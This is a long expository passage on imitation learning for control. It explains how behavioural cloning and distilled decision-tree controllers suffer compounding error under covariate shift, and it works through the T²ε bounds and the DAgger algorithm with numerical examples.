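# Compounding error and covariate shift when an imitation controller runs in closed loop

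## How a close copy of a controller can still drift away

In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying the actions of something that already acts well. The oldest uses copy people, as when a neural network learns to steer from a human driver. In a newer use, engineers take a neural network that already controls a drone or a balancing robot and fit a simpler controller, such as a decision tree or a short program, to its decisions. The copy may agree with the network almost everywhere on recorded data, but it can still fail badly once it runs the machine on its own, because its small errors carry the machine into situations that the recorded data never covered.

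The machine under control is the *plant*, whether it is a physical van or a simulated one. At each step the plant is in some *state*, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds. A *policy*, or controller, is a rule that maps the state to an action. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, write the plant's behaviour as a single equation,

next state = f(state, action, disturbance),

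where the disturbance is whatever the policy does not choose, such as wind. When a policy picks each action from the current state, and that action helps to determine the state from which it picks the next one, the system runs in *closed loop*. The *horizon*, written T, is the number of steps in a run.

The policy being imitated is the *teacher*, here usually a trained neural network. The simpler policy that imitates it is the *surrogate*, and making one from the other is called distillation. Engineers distil neural controllers because it is so hard to prove things about them. Verifying a network is NP-hard, as Farooq and Iqbal (2026) point out in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, so exact methods can need time that grows exponentially with the network's size. A decision tree is a set of threshold tests with an action at the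 end of each path, so a program can check it path by path. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) checked how much a game state could change before their tree changed its action. This took under 3 seconds per state, while a leading tool for networks needed up to 649 seconds and once gave no answer within an hour.

The simplest way to make a surrogate is *behavioural cloning*. Someone records the teacher's runs, collects the pairs of state and action, and fits the surrogate to them once by supervised learning, the standard method of fitting a function to labelled examples. For continuous actions, the fit usually minimises the squared distance between the surrogate's action and the teacher's. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives pseudocode in which the algorithm flattens all the runs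 into one list of separate pairs and then shuffles it. This step discards the information in the runs about how one action led to the next state.

Two numbers measure how closely the surrogate copies the teacher. The *on-teacher error* is the surrogate's average imitation error on states that the teacher visits, written ε when it is a rate of wrong actions. *Fidelity* is the share of a set of states on which surrogate and teacher choose the same action. Farooq and Iqbal distilled the networks that steer a small team of simulated drones. They fitted a tree for each drone to 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes, then compared tree and network on 20,000 further pairs. Fidelity averaged 97.9%, or about 420 disagreements in 20,000 pairs.

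A run in their set-up lasts up to 200 steps, so a tree with a 2.1% error rate would choose about four wrong actions in a full run. This assumes that the rate stays the same on the states the tree itself brings about, which can't be determined from its score on recorded states.

### Why control differs from ordinary prediction

A program that reads the handwritten amounts on cheques has no influence on which cheques it receives. Misreading the third cheque does not change the fourth. The cheques it reads in service therefore resemble the ones in its test set, and its error rate on the test set is a fair estimate of its error rate in service. This estimate assumes that the examples are independent and all come from the same distribution, which statisticians abbreviate as i.i.d.

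A controller breaks the assumption every time it acts. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from this point, and their notation makes it exact. Write d(π) for the distribution of states, averaged over the T steps of a run, when policy π is in control. Behavioural cloning chooses the surrogate that has the smallest average error over d(teacher). What counts in use is the surrogate's average error over d(surrogate). *Covariate shift* is the difference between the two sets of states: those in the training data and those that the surrogate meets when it is in control. (A covariate, in statistics, is an input variable.)

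The surrogate causes this shift itself, whereas in most of machine learning a shift comes from outside, as when a hospital buys a new scanner and the images change. This shift is hard to correct for in advance because d(surrogate) depends on a policy that does not exist until training ends, and any change to the policy changes the distribution again. Ross and colleagues note that, with a complex plant, the only way to find out which states a policy visits is to run it.

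*Compounding error* is the growth of the gap between surrogate and teacher during a run, as earlier errors cause later ones. In Santana's description, a slightly wrong action leads to a state that the teacher rarely or never visited. The training data include little about that state, so the surrogate is more likely to choose wrongly there, and the next state is less familiar still. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) defines the problem by its size. The final difference between the two policies' runs can be far larger than the error on the demonstration data, typically by a factor that depends on the horizon. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning-based robotics, concludes that low imitation error does not guarantee success in closed loop. Its example is a robot whose slightly misaligned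 grasp gives it a view that no demonstration contained.

### A sideways offset, worked through

A plant with one number in its state is enough to show all of this. Picture a vehicle on a straight track, and let y be its sideways offset from the centre line. The plant follows

next y = 1.2y + u,

where u is the steering action. With u = 0, any offset grows by a fifth at every step, much as a trailer swings wider when a driver reverses it without correcting. The teacher plays u = −0.7y. Put that into the equation and it becomes next y = 0.5y, so the teacher halves every offset. States with |y| above 5 are unsafe, because there the vehicle has left the track.

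The training data come from runs of the teacher that start on the centre line on a calm day, so y and the teacher's action are both 0 at every step. A decision tree learns by using thresholds on variables to split the samples into groups with different actions. Because every sample has y = 0, no threshold on y can split them, and the tree contains no test on y, however large it grows. It therefore gives the same action at y = 0 and at y = 4. That action might be 0.001 instead of 0, perhaps from rounding.

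With the tree in control, the offset is 0.001 after one step, 0.0022 after two and 0.00364 after three. Each push joins the total and then grows by a fifth per step along with everything before it. The sum is a geometric series, and after t steps the offset is

y = 0.005(1.2^t − 1).

| Step | Offset y with the tree in control | Action the teacher would take there | Size of the tree's error there |
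|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.026 | −0.018 | 0.019 |
| 20 | 0.19 | −0.13 | 0.13 |
| 30 | 1.18 | −0.83 | 0.83 |
| 38 | 5.10 | −3.57 | 3.57 |

At step 20 the vehicle has covered less than 4% of the distance to the edge, so anyone who stopped the test there would probably approve the tree. But the offset first exceeds 1 at step 30 and 5 at step 38.

Give the teacher the same constant push of 0.001 and the equation is next y = 0.5y + 0.001. The offset creeps up towards 0.002 and stays within it for ever. So the push alone does not explain the failure, and a little algebra shows what does. At offset y the tree's action differs from the teacher's by e = 0.001 + 0.7y, which means that the tree's run also obeys

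next y = 0.5y + e.

This form keeps the teacher's damping and shows that all of the growth comes from e. If the tree's error had been 0.001 at every state, its run would have matched the pushed teacher's and stayed within 0.002 of the centre. But the error was 0.001 only at y = 0, the one point where it was measured. Covariate shift and compounding error describe the same process, in which the error moves y and the new y increases the error.

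### What the failure needs

Drift needs something to start it, but a tiny error or disturbance is enough. Making the tree ten times more accurate, with an action of 0.0001, only delays the offset from passing the limit of 5 from step 38 to step 51. Even a tree that fits the training data perfectly can drift. A tree that outputs exactly 0 has no on-teacher error, but a single gust that moves the vehicle by 0.001 sends it past the limit 47 steps later, because the tree doesn't respond to an offset.

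In the example, the drift keeps growing only because the plant also amplifies offsets. If the 1.2 is changed to 0.8, so that offsets shrink by themselves, the same faulty tree drifts to 0.005 and stops there. How strongly a plant amplifies a disturbance can vary from state to state. *DRAP* (2026), a method for training robots on a succession of tasks, estimates how much a small deviation at each demonstrated state would grow in one step, and gives more weight in training to the states where the growth is larger. That is sensible if the demonstrations contain the dangerous states. It would not help the tree in the example, because every sample has y = 0 and reweighting cannot add samples with other values. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that in more complicated systems the surrogate's own feedback can destabilise even a plant that is stable by itself.

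The remaining cause is the data, which contained no examples of the correction. A tree with a fixed action on each path can only approximate the sloping line u = −0.7y by steps, but a very crude approximation would be enough. For example, a tree with two tests could play −0.3 when y is above 0.1, +0.3 when y is below −0.1, and the faulty 0.001 in between. Started at the centre, it would hold the offset within 0.18 indefinitely. The tree could have learned something like these three actions from a handful of runs that began off centre. But y was 0 throughout the teacher's runs, so no learning method could have used them to distinguish the teacher's rule from "always play 0". Holding back some of those runs for testing would not have exposed the problem, for the same reason.

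### ALVINN and the missing mistakes

The difficulty is about as old as neural network driving. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van along roads. It took in a coarse video image and laser range readings and output one of 45 steering directions. Pomerleau's paper *ALVINN* describes training the network on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, seen from many positions and angles. The correct answer for each picture was the curve that would bring the van back to the centre of the road 7 metres ahead, so every off-centre picture came with a correction. The trained network drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second.

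Pomerleau used synthetic images mainly because collecting enough real ones in every kind of light would have been laborious. The ALVINN paper's closing discussion describes a plan to train on real images while a person drives, and identifies a second problem, which is that the network needs examples of how to return to the road centre after a mistake as well as examples of accurate driving. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) credits the covariate shift problem to Pomerleau's 1988 work, although that paper does not use the term.

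In a follow-up paper, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau carried out the plan. He observed that a good driver keeps to the middle of the road, so a network trained on that person's driving gets no examples of recovery. This is the same problem as in the offset tree example, but with camera images. To supply the missing examples, software shifted each real image by up to 1.25 metres to either side and rotated it by up to 6 degrees, producing 14 extra views of the road as it would look from a van that had strayed. A simple steering model then calculated how the driver's action would have to change to bring the van back to the point the driver had been aiming for. With these images in the training set, the network learned a new road in about five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour, and could then drive at up to 20.

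The method covered only one kind of unfamiliar state. Trained on a dirt road with a ditch along its right side, the network drove well in that direction but swerved from edge to edge in the other, because it had come to rely on the ditch, which was now on the left. This change in the input came from a person's decision to turn the van round, not from the network's own steering, and shifting and rotating the original images could not have produced views with the ditch on the left.

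### Copying a network instead of a person

Pomerleau needed the invented images and the steering model because he could not practically ask the driver thousands of times what to do from 1.25 metres off centre. When the teacher is a network, that obstacle mostly disappears, and distillation is in several ways easier than imitating a human driver.

A network teacher is usually memoryless, meaning that its action depends only on the current state, so the same state always produces the same action. Human demonstrators are less consistent. Santana describes some who overshoot turns, hesitate and move jerkily, and a surrogate that copied them perfectly would copy those habits too. Bastani and colleagues assume that the teacher's rule does not change over time, and remark that this typically holds in practice. One partial exception to memorylessness is Farooq and Iqbal's work, where some of the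 inputs available to the trees summarise the drone's last few steps, although fewer than 5% of the trees' tests used them.

Consistent labels do not guarantee a close fit, however. When Farooq and Iqbal gave their trees only the drones' raw 14-number observations, accuracy was 78.2%. With 50 hand-designed inputs, such as distances to neighbours and counts of messages received, fidelity rose to 97.9%. A tree tests one input at a time, so a small tree may be unable to work out a quantity that a network easily computes from several numbers, unless that quantity is supplied as an input.

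The larger difference is that anyone who has the network can query it at any state, including states it would never visit, with a single evaluation. In the offset example, one query at y = 1 returns −0.7, which is the information the tree lacked. Some networks, including the teachers that Bastani and colleagues used, also estimate how much future reward each available action would bring, so the person training the tree can see how much a mistake would matter in each state.

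Engineers usually have a simulator too, often the one in which the network trained. They can let a bad surrogate crash there repeatedly, which would be unacceptable with a real van on a campus path. But a simulator alone doesn't provide the equations needed for a proof. Bastani and colleagues could run the Atari game Pong as often as they wanted, but without a mathematical model of the game, they could not prove that their tree played it correctly. They instead did the proof for a simplified version whose rules they could write down.

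Much of the theory of imitation concerns a learner that has only a fixed set of recorded runs and cannot query the teacher or experiment on the plant. Simchowitz and colleagues call this the non-interactive setting. Distilling a tree by behavioural cloning adopts this setting by choice, since it queries the teacher only at the states the teacher visited.

Querying the network everywhere is practical only when the state has few dimensions. For a single offset, a few dozen values of y would cover the track. With M values for each of n state variables, there are M^n combinations, which is the same arithmetic that Gammelli and colleagues give for why exact planning methods break down on robots. Ten values for each of the 14 numbers in a drone's raw observation make 100 trillion queries, or about three years of work at a million queries a second. Most of those queries would cover situations that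 no drone ever gets into, and a tree small enough to verify would use much of its limited size on them. Someone therefore has to choose which states to label. Behavioural cloning labels the states that the teacher visits, while DAgger (dataset aggregation) runs the surrogate and labels the states that it reaches.

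## Proofs that count wrong actions: the cost of copying from teacher runs alone

Behavioural cloning makes the surrogate's error small on the states the teacher visits, but the surrogate then runs on its own. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved an upper bound on how much the surrogate's total cost over a run can exceed the teacher's. For a given error ε on the teacher's states, the bound grows with the square of the horizon.

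The theorem counts wrong actions, so it suits a plant with a short list of actions, such as left, straight and right, where the surrogate either matches the teacher or doesn't. (With continuous steering, almost every action differs from the teacher's in some decimal place, which puts ε close to 1. Proofs for that case measure distances instead, and there the growth can be exponential.) Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a step spent off the road and 0 for any other. If J is the expected total cost of a run of T steps, the theorem, as Ross and colleagues state it, is

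J(surrogate) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε.

### Where the two factors of T come from

The proof compares two runs that start in the same state and meet the same disturbances, one with the teacher in control and one with the surrogate. The runs are identical until the surrogate first chooses a different action from the teacher, so that first mistake happens in a state the teacher's run also reaches. The on-teacher error therefore gives the right probability of a first mistake, but it doesn't measure what happens afterwards.

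If ε_t is the error rate at step t of the teacher's runs, and ε is the average of these rates over all T steps, then the rates add up to Tε. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, so the chance of a first mistake by step t is at most ε₁ + … + ε_t, which is at most Tε.

The proof assumes the worst case after the first mistake, a cost of 1 at every step until the run ends. So at any step t, the surrogate's expected cost exceeds the teacher's by at most the chance that a mistake has already happened, which is at most Tε. Summing over T steps bounds the total excess cost by T × Tε = T²ε. One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of steps over which it can add cost.

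### A plant where one mistake is permanent

The assumption of full cost after one mistake holds exactly for some plants. One example is a vehicle on a narrow road beside a ditch. Each step brings a new view of the road, drawn at random. The teacher always picks the right action and stays on the road, so its cost is 0. Any wrong action puts the vehicle in the ditch, where it stays until the end of the run at a cost of 1 per step. The surrogate picks the wrong action for one view in a thousand.

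With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the expected number of wrong steps would be only 0.1 if errors did not compound and each mistake affected a single step. In the ditch plant, the surrogate is in the ditch at step t with probability 1 − 0.999^t, which sums to 4.89 over 100 steps. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, get the same sum by multiplying the chance that the first mistake falls at step t, ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), by the T − t + 1 steps it spoils, and adding these products over t.

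| Horizon T | Cost if errors did not compound (εT) | Cost in the ditch plant | Bound (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.89 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the expected number of wrong actions, which is consistent with quadratic growth. The growth slows at long horizons only because the vehicle is probably already in the ditch by then. A run of T steps can contain at most T wrong actions, so the bound is informative only while Tε is below 1.

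The expected cost in the ditch plant is about half the bound because the surrogate is equally likely to go wrong at every step. Bagnell, Duisterhof and colleagues (2025), in *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, make the same assumption in a short derivation for students and get εT(T − 1)/2, or 4.95 here. But ε is an average over the run, and early mistakes lead to more steps in the ditch than late ones. Suppose the surrogate has a 10% chance of going wrong at the first step and no chance after that. Its average error over 100 steps is still 0.001, but one run in ten spends all 100 steps in the ditch, so the expected cost is 10, exactly the bound. If the same 10% falls on the last step instead, the average error is unchanged but the expected cost is 0.1, a hundredth as much.

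Ross and Bagnell's example reaches the bound in this way, so no proof that uses only ε and T can improve on it. Ross and colleagues report the example's total cost as (1 − εT)J(teacher) + T²ε, which is equivalent to incurring the full cost T with probability εT.

Quadratic growth can also occur when recovery is possible. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before, using the correct previous item during training and its own previous output afterwards. The formula they quote for the expected number of mistakes fits a sequence of 0s and 1s in which one slip reverses every later item until another slip reverses them back. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, it gives 4.73 mistakes. A second slip would make the later items correct again, but at this rate a run of 100 steps will seldom contain two.

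### When the teacher could have recovered

In most plants, a wrong action is easier to recover from than in the ditch plant. Bagnell and colleagues contrast a misstep on a wide, flat field with one on a narrow mountain ridge. A plant's recoverability, u, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. In the ditch plant, u is 100, the whole length of the run, because nobody can drive out of the ditch. If the teacher could get back on the road in the next step, u would be 1.

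The cost of cloning need not fall with u, because the teacher's runs again contain no recovery to copy. If the surrogate steers straight ahead in the ditch, the cost stays at 4.89. A small u means that the teacher could repair the damage, but the surrogate is in control.

Recoverability does help once the error rate, ε′, is measured on the states the surrogate itself reaches. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most uTε′. Their proof compares a series of runs in which the surrogate acts first and the teacher takes over for the remaining steps. The surrogate takes no steps in the first run, one in the second, two in the third, and so on until it takes all T. Neighbouring runs differ only in who acts at a single step, in a state that the surrogate has reached by itself. If the two policies agree there, the cost doesn't change, and if they disagree, it rises by at most u.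 The T differences therefore add up to at most u times the expected number of disagreements, which is uTε′.

When the ditch has a way out, every step the surrogate spends in it is a disagreement, because the teacher would be driving out. So ε′ is 0.0489, about 49 times the error on the teacher's states, and uTε′ is 4.89, which equals the true cost. If the surrogate kept its error at 0.001 on its own states, its cost would be at most 0.1. DAgger is designed to reduce this error. If the ditch is permanent, however, u equals T and the bound is quadratic in T again, even for a surrogate trained on its own states.

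How far ε′ can exceed ε depends on how well the teacher's runs cover the surrogate's states. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) defines C as the largest factor by which any state is more common in the surrogate's runs than in the teacher's. Then ε′ is at most Cε, and the extra cost is at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε, so coverage improves the bound only when Cu is below T. In the ditch example, C is infinite because the teacher is never in the ditch. Suppose instead that gusts blow the teacher into the ditch for one step in a thousand, so that its runs include some data from there. For a surrogate that spends 2% of its steps in the ditch, C is 20, and with u = 1 the bound falls from 10 to 2.

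### How fast the cost falls with more teacher runs

The T²ε bound takes ε as given. It doesn't show how quickly ε falls as more runs are recorded, or whether a better learning method could avoid the quadratic growth. Rajaraman and colleagues answer both questions for *tabular* problems, in which the plant has a finite number of states, |S|, and the learner stores a separate action for each. The teacher's and learner's policies can both use a different rule at each time step, so the teacher's action in a state at step 3 may not be its action in the same state at step 40.

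A surrogate cloned from N recorded runs of a deterministic teacher copies the teacher exactly except in states that no run visited at that time step, so it can make mistakes only there. If a state has probability p at some step, all N runs miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, so the state adds at most p(1 − p)^N to the expected error, which is at most 1/N for any p. Summing over all |S| states gives an error rate of at most |S|/N, so by the T²ε bound the extra cost is at most |S|T²/N.

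Rajaraman and colleagues then prove that no learner can do better on every problem. For any method of learning from N runs, there is a plant and a deterministic teacher for which the expected extra cost is at least a constant times |S|T²/N (or times T, if that is smaller). In a state that never came up, the learner has no information about the teacher's action or about where any action leads. The ditch plant shows this effect if its road has many rare views, each with its own safe action and a chance of about 1/N of appearing at any given step. After N runs, more than a third of these views will not have appeared at that step. The chance of meeting an unseen view is therefore on the order of |S|/N at every step, and a wrong guess adds cost at every remaining step of the run.

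This result is stronger than Ross and Bagnell's example, which had a built-in error rate. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behavioural cloning solves that example perfectly after a single teacher run.

Their lower bound also holds if the learner controls the plant for N runs and asks the teacher for the right action in each state it reaches. DAgger works this way, so in the worst case it cannot improve on cloning. But an engineer distilling a network with a simulator has two advantages that the theorem excludes. The engineer can query the network about any state, not just the plant's current one, and can know the plant's behaviour in advance. For a learner that has the plant's transition probabilities, Rajaraman and colleagues give a method whose extra cost is of the order of |S|T^1.5/N or better, and prove that no method can get below the order of |S|T/N.

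### Counting wrong runs instead of wrong steps

Four years later Foster, Block and Misra obtained growth proportional to T from teacher runs alone. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, summarise the result and sketch a proof. Let Π be the set of policies that the learner can choose from, and |Π| their number. If the teacher is deterministic, Π is finite and the teacher is one of its members, the extra cost after N runs is of the order of

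T log|Π| / N.

The surrogate has to train with *log-loss*. It gives a probability to every action, and its penalty at each recorded state is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the teacher's action. Because the plant's own randomness does not depend on the policy, minimising the total penalty means choosing the policy under which the recorded runs, taken as wholes, are most probable. Standard theory then limits how much the surrogate's distribution of whole runs can differ from the teacher's. For a deterministic teacher the difference is of the order of log|Π|/N, and a run that differs costs at most T extra. (For a teacher that acts partly at random, the rate is T√(log|Π|/N), which falls more slowly as runs accumulate.)

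If every policy in Π always gives the same action in the same state, as an ordinary decision tree does, a shorter proof gives the same rate without log-loss. If a candidate disagrees with the teacher somewhere in a share p of the teacher's runs, it matches all N recorded runs with probability (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN). By a union bound over the |Π| candidates, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that matches all the recorded runs has a p of at most log(|Π|/δ)/N. The extra cost of any such candidate is at most Tp. The proof treats each run as one example, so a run with fifty disagreements counts once, because only the first can make the surrogate's run diverge from the teacher's.

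This linear rate is compatible with the quadratic lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues because log|Π| can contain the second factor of T. Suppose there are 100 states, two actions, a horizon of 100 and 100,000 recorded runs. If the rule can change at every step, there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 separate decisions to learn and 2^10,000 possible policies. The logarithm of that number is 6,931, so the formula gives a cost of about 6.9, the same order of magnitude as the 10 given by the tabular formula, |S|T²/N. If one rule serves for the whole run, there are only 2^100 policies and the cost is about 0.07, because each run provides up to 100 examples of the same rule instead of one example of each of 100 rules.

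This comparison favours distillation. Network teachers usually apply the same rule at every step, as Bastani and colleagues assume, and so do trees. Small trees also form a small class. Suppose a tree has 31 tests and 32 final actions, each test picks one of 50 inputs and one of 100 thresholds, and there are five actions to choose from. There are at most 5,000^31 × 5^32 such trees, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 316. If one of them matches the teacher at every step of 100,000 recorded runs, then with 95% confidence it will disagree somewhere in at most 0.32% of new teacher runs. Over 200 steps, the extra cost is at most 0.64. A simulator can often supply 100,000 runs easily, but it is hard to find a tree that agrees with the teacher at every step of all of them.

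### When no surrogate in the class matches the teacher

*Expert realizability* is the assumption that the teacher is among the policies the learner can choose from. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) notes that much earlier work on imitation relies on it, although a perfect match is often impossible in practice. For example, a self-driving car does not perceive the road as a human driver does. A distilled tree may have the same inputs as the network but still be too small to reproduce the network's decisions, because engineers keep it small so that they can verify it.

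More data then lowers the error rate only towards that of the best tree of the permitted size, and the T²ε bound applies to the error that remains. The trees that Farooq and Iqbal fitted to drone networks disagreed with the networks on 2.1% of recorded states, in runs of up to 200 steps. For such a tree T²ε is 840, over four times the most that a run could cost, so the theorem gives no protection. Counting the runs that contain a disagreement doesn't help either, because 98.6% of full-length teacher runs would contain at least one if disagreements fell independently across steps. To bring the bound on extra cost below 1, the tree would need fewer than one disagreement in 40,000 states, and Farooq and Iqbal's test set of 20,000 states was too small to measure a rate that low.

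Ross and Bagnell's example has a built-in error rate, so it is a poor guide to a learner that could memorise the right actions. It is more relevant to a tree with a size limit, because the limit also builds in an error rate. Worse, the limit influences where the errors occur. If the teacher is in the ditch for one step in a thousand, a tree that ignores the ditch loses at most 0.1 percentage points of fidelity. When the tree has few tests available, behavioural cloning will therefore tend to use them elsewhere, and the tree may leave out the recovery even though the data contain it.

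Spencer and colleagues describe a related failure in a car approaching a yellow light. A human driver who is braking was almost always braking a moment earlier, so the previous action predicts the current one nearly perfectly on recorded data. A surrogate that relies on this shortcut will keep braking after it brakes once by mistake. A tree with few tests is likely to test the previous action if it is available as an input, because few other inputs would raise fidelity so much.

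Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems into three regimes. In the Easy regime, the class contains the teacher, and behavioural cloning drives ε to zero with enough data. In the other two, the class does not contain the teacher. In the Goldilocks regime, the teacher's runs still cover every state the surrogate will visit, so C is finite. In the Hard regime, the teacher's runs miss some of those states, and quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case unless the learner can query the teacher again.

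Spencer and colleagues also argue that standard tests of imitation learning fall into the Easy regime. They trained teachers by reinforcement learning on simulated control tasks, recorded 25 runs of each and cloned them without restricting the size of the clone. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, teacher and clone both scored 500. On Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, the clone averaged 5,349 against the teacher's 5,496, and on HalfCheetah it slightly outscored the teacher, with 4,605 against 4,487. The largest gap was on Ant, a four-legged robot, where the clone scored 3,353 against 4,186, though both scores varied widely. They also repeated experiments in which earlier papers had reported poor results for cloning, and got reasonable results with better optimisation and different kinds of model.

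Like distillation, these experiments used trained policies as teachers. They are good evidence that a flexible enough surrogate can avoid compounding error. They don't show that a tree with thirty tests can avoid it, because the size limit can move the problem out of the Easy regime.

For the Goldilocks regime, Spencer and colleagues propose ALICE, a family of methods that use a simulator but don't query the teacher again. One version runs the current surrogate in the simulator to find which states it visits. It then retrains on the old teacher data, giving more weight to states that the surrogate visits more often than the teacher did. This weighting could lead a size-limited tree to use one of its tests on the ditch. The extra cost is at most Tu(ε + γ), where ε is now the weighted error rate and γ is the error in estimating the weights. This bound is linear in T when u is small. Plain cloning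 already did so well on the benchmarks that they could not show any advantage for ALICE.

In the Hard regime, reweighting cannot help, for the same reason it could not help the offset tree. The learner needs new answers from the teacher, which a network can give but a human demonstrator often cannot.

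## Proofs about training on the surrogate's own states: DAgger and its variants

The extra cost is at most uTε′, where u is the plant's recoverability and ε′ is the error rate on the surrogate's own states. This bound is a reason to collect the training data from those states, but they depend on a surrogate that does not exist yet.

### One policy for each time step

In 2010 Ross and Bagnell proposed *forward training*, which avoids the difficulty by fitting a separate policy for each time step. The first policy learns the teacher's actions in the starting states. The engineer runs that policy for one step, asks the teacher how it would act in the resulting states, and fits the second policy to those actions. The third policy learns from the states that the first two lead to, and so on up to step T. Because all earlier policies are final before the next one is trained, each policy trains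 on the same distribution of states that it will meet in use. Its training error is therefore a fair estimate of ε′, and the uTε′ bound applies directly.

The drawback is that a run of 200 steps needs 200 policies, trained in order, and Ross and colleagues point out that the engineer cannot stop training before the last one. This is especially awkward for distillation, where the aim is a single small tree that a program can check. Each tree would also learn from only one time step's data, although the teacher's rule is usually the same at every step.

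Ross and Bagnell's other method, SMILe, produces one policy for the whole run, but at every step that policy uses a surrogate chosen at random from all those trained so far, including the bad ones. In a kart-racing game, Ross and colleagues found that a SMILe controller still fell off the track about twice a lap after 20 rounds of training.

### The DAgger algorithm

DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, trains a single deterministic policy. In its simplest form it works like this:

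1. Run the teacher, record the states and the teacher's actions, and fit a first surrogate to them. This is ordinary behavioural cloning.
2. Run the current surrogate and record the states it reaches.
3. Query the teacher in each of those states. The teacher's action becomes the label, whatever the surrogate did there.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier data and fit a new surrogate to the whole set.
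5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for N rounds, then compare the surrogates on validation data and keep the best.

In step 2 of the general form, the teacher acts with probability β_i at each time step of round i, and the surrogate acts otherwise. The first surrogates make many mistakes, and without the teacher's help they may spend most of their runs in states that a better surrogate would never visit. Ross and colleagues saw this in the game Super Mario Bros., where the teacher was a planning program that could read the game's internal state. Early surrogates often got stuck against an obstacle and filled the dataset with copies of the same scene. On stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, the surrogate travelled 3,030 units on average when β_i halved in each round, and 2,980 when the teacher stopped acting after the first round. The difference is small, and Ross and colleagues note that the simple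 form often performs best.

Sharing control also makes the data less relevant, because the states come from the mixture instead of the surrogate alone. The surrogate acts at every step of a run with probability (1 − β_i)^T, which is at least 1 − Tβ_i, so this bound guarantees a small mismatch only when β_i is well below 1/T. In Mario, where a stage took about 150 steps, a β_i that starts at 1 stays above 1/150 for 8 rounds if it halves each round, and for 48 rounds if it shrinks by a tenth each round. Ross and colleagues also tried the slower schedule, and the surrogate was still improving when they stopped after 20 rounds. The theorem requires only that the average of β_i over all rounds tends to zero.

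### From no regret to a bound on cost

The proof treats DAgger as a case of *online learning*, in which data arrive in rounds and can change arbitrarily from one round to the next. In each round the learner commits to a policy, then sees the new examples and incurs its error on them. The learner's *regret* after N rounds is its average error minus that of the single policy that, in hindsight, would have had the lowest average error over those rounds. A *no-regret* method is one whose regret tends to zero or below as N grows, so in the long run it does at least as well as the best single policy.

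One simple method is follow-the-leader, which always uses the policy that would have done best on all the rounds so far. DAgger does this when it refits the surrogate to the pooled data. Follow-the-leader is no-regret if the loss is *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl as the policy's parameters change. Such a loss has a single minimum, and after a hundred rounds of data, one more round can move it only slightly. Regret then falls roughly as 1/N.

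The link to control comes from how the proof defines a round. The examples in round i are the states that surrogate i visits, so the error that surrogate i incurs in that round is exactly its error on its own states, ε′_i. To keep the argument short, suppose that the surrogate has sole control and that each round contains unlimited runs. Write ε_N for the average error, over all N rounds, of the best single policy in hindsight, and γ_N for the regret. Then

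smallest ε′_i ≤ average ε′_i = ε_N + γ_N.

The first step holds because the smallest of a set of numbers is never above their average, and the second is the definition of regret. At least one surrogate in the sequence therefore has an error of at most ε_N + γ_N on its own states. Applying the uTε′ bound to that surrogate gives

J(best surrogate) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε_N + uTγ_N.

The last term approaches zero as the number of rounds, N, grows. Ross and colleagues state that on the order of uT rounds, up to logarithmic factors, reduce it to a constant. With u = 5 and T = 200, the regret has to fall below 0.001 to contribute less than 1 to the bound. That would take about 1,000 rounds if regret were exactly 1/N. Engineers usually stop much sooner. Ross and colleagues ran 20 rounds in their experiments, and Bastani and colleagues used 80 for Pong.

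A finite number of runs also introduces sampling error. For m runs in each of N rounds and losses between 0 and 1, Ross and colleagues add √(2 log(1/δ)/(mN)) to the error rate, where δ is the chance that the bound fails. With T = 200, getting this term below 1/T with 95% confidence takes about 240,000 runs in total, or 48 million labelled states. They expect that a finer proof could reduce the number of runs from the order of T² to roughly the order of T.

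DAgger's bound has u in place of one factor of T in the cloning bound, T²ε. It also has ε_N in place of ε, and ε_N will often be larger, because the surrogates' states are more varied than the teacher's and so are harder to fit with one small tree. Suppose a tree of a given size can reach an error rate of 0.02 on the teacher's states but only 0.05 on the pooled ones. With u = 5 and T = 200, the cloning bound is 800, four times the highest possible cost of a run, and DAgger's is 50 plus the regret term. With u = 200, the 50 would become 2,000, making DAgger's bound even looser than the cloning bound.

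### The sideways offset, round by round

The cloned tree for the vehicle on the straight track was trained only on y = 0, and it output 0.001 everywhere. At each step, the plant updated y to 1.2y + u, where u is the steering action, and the teacher chose u = −0.7y. Suppose an engineer now applies DAgger and ends each run once |y| exceeds 1.

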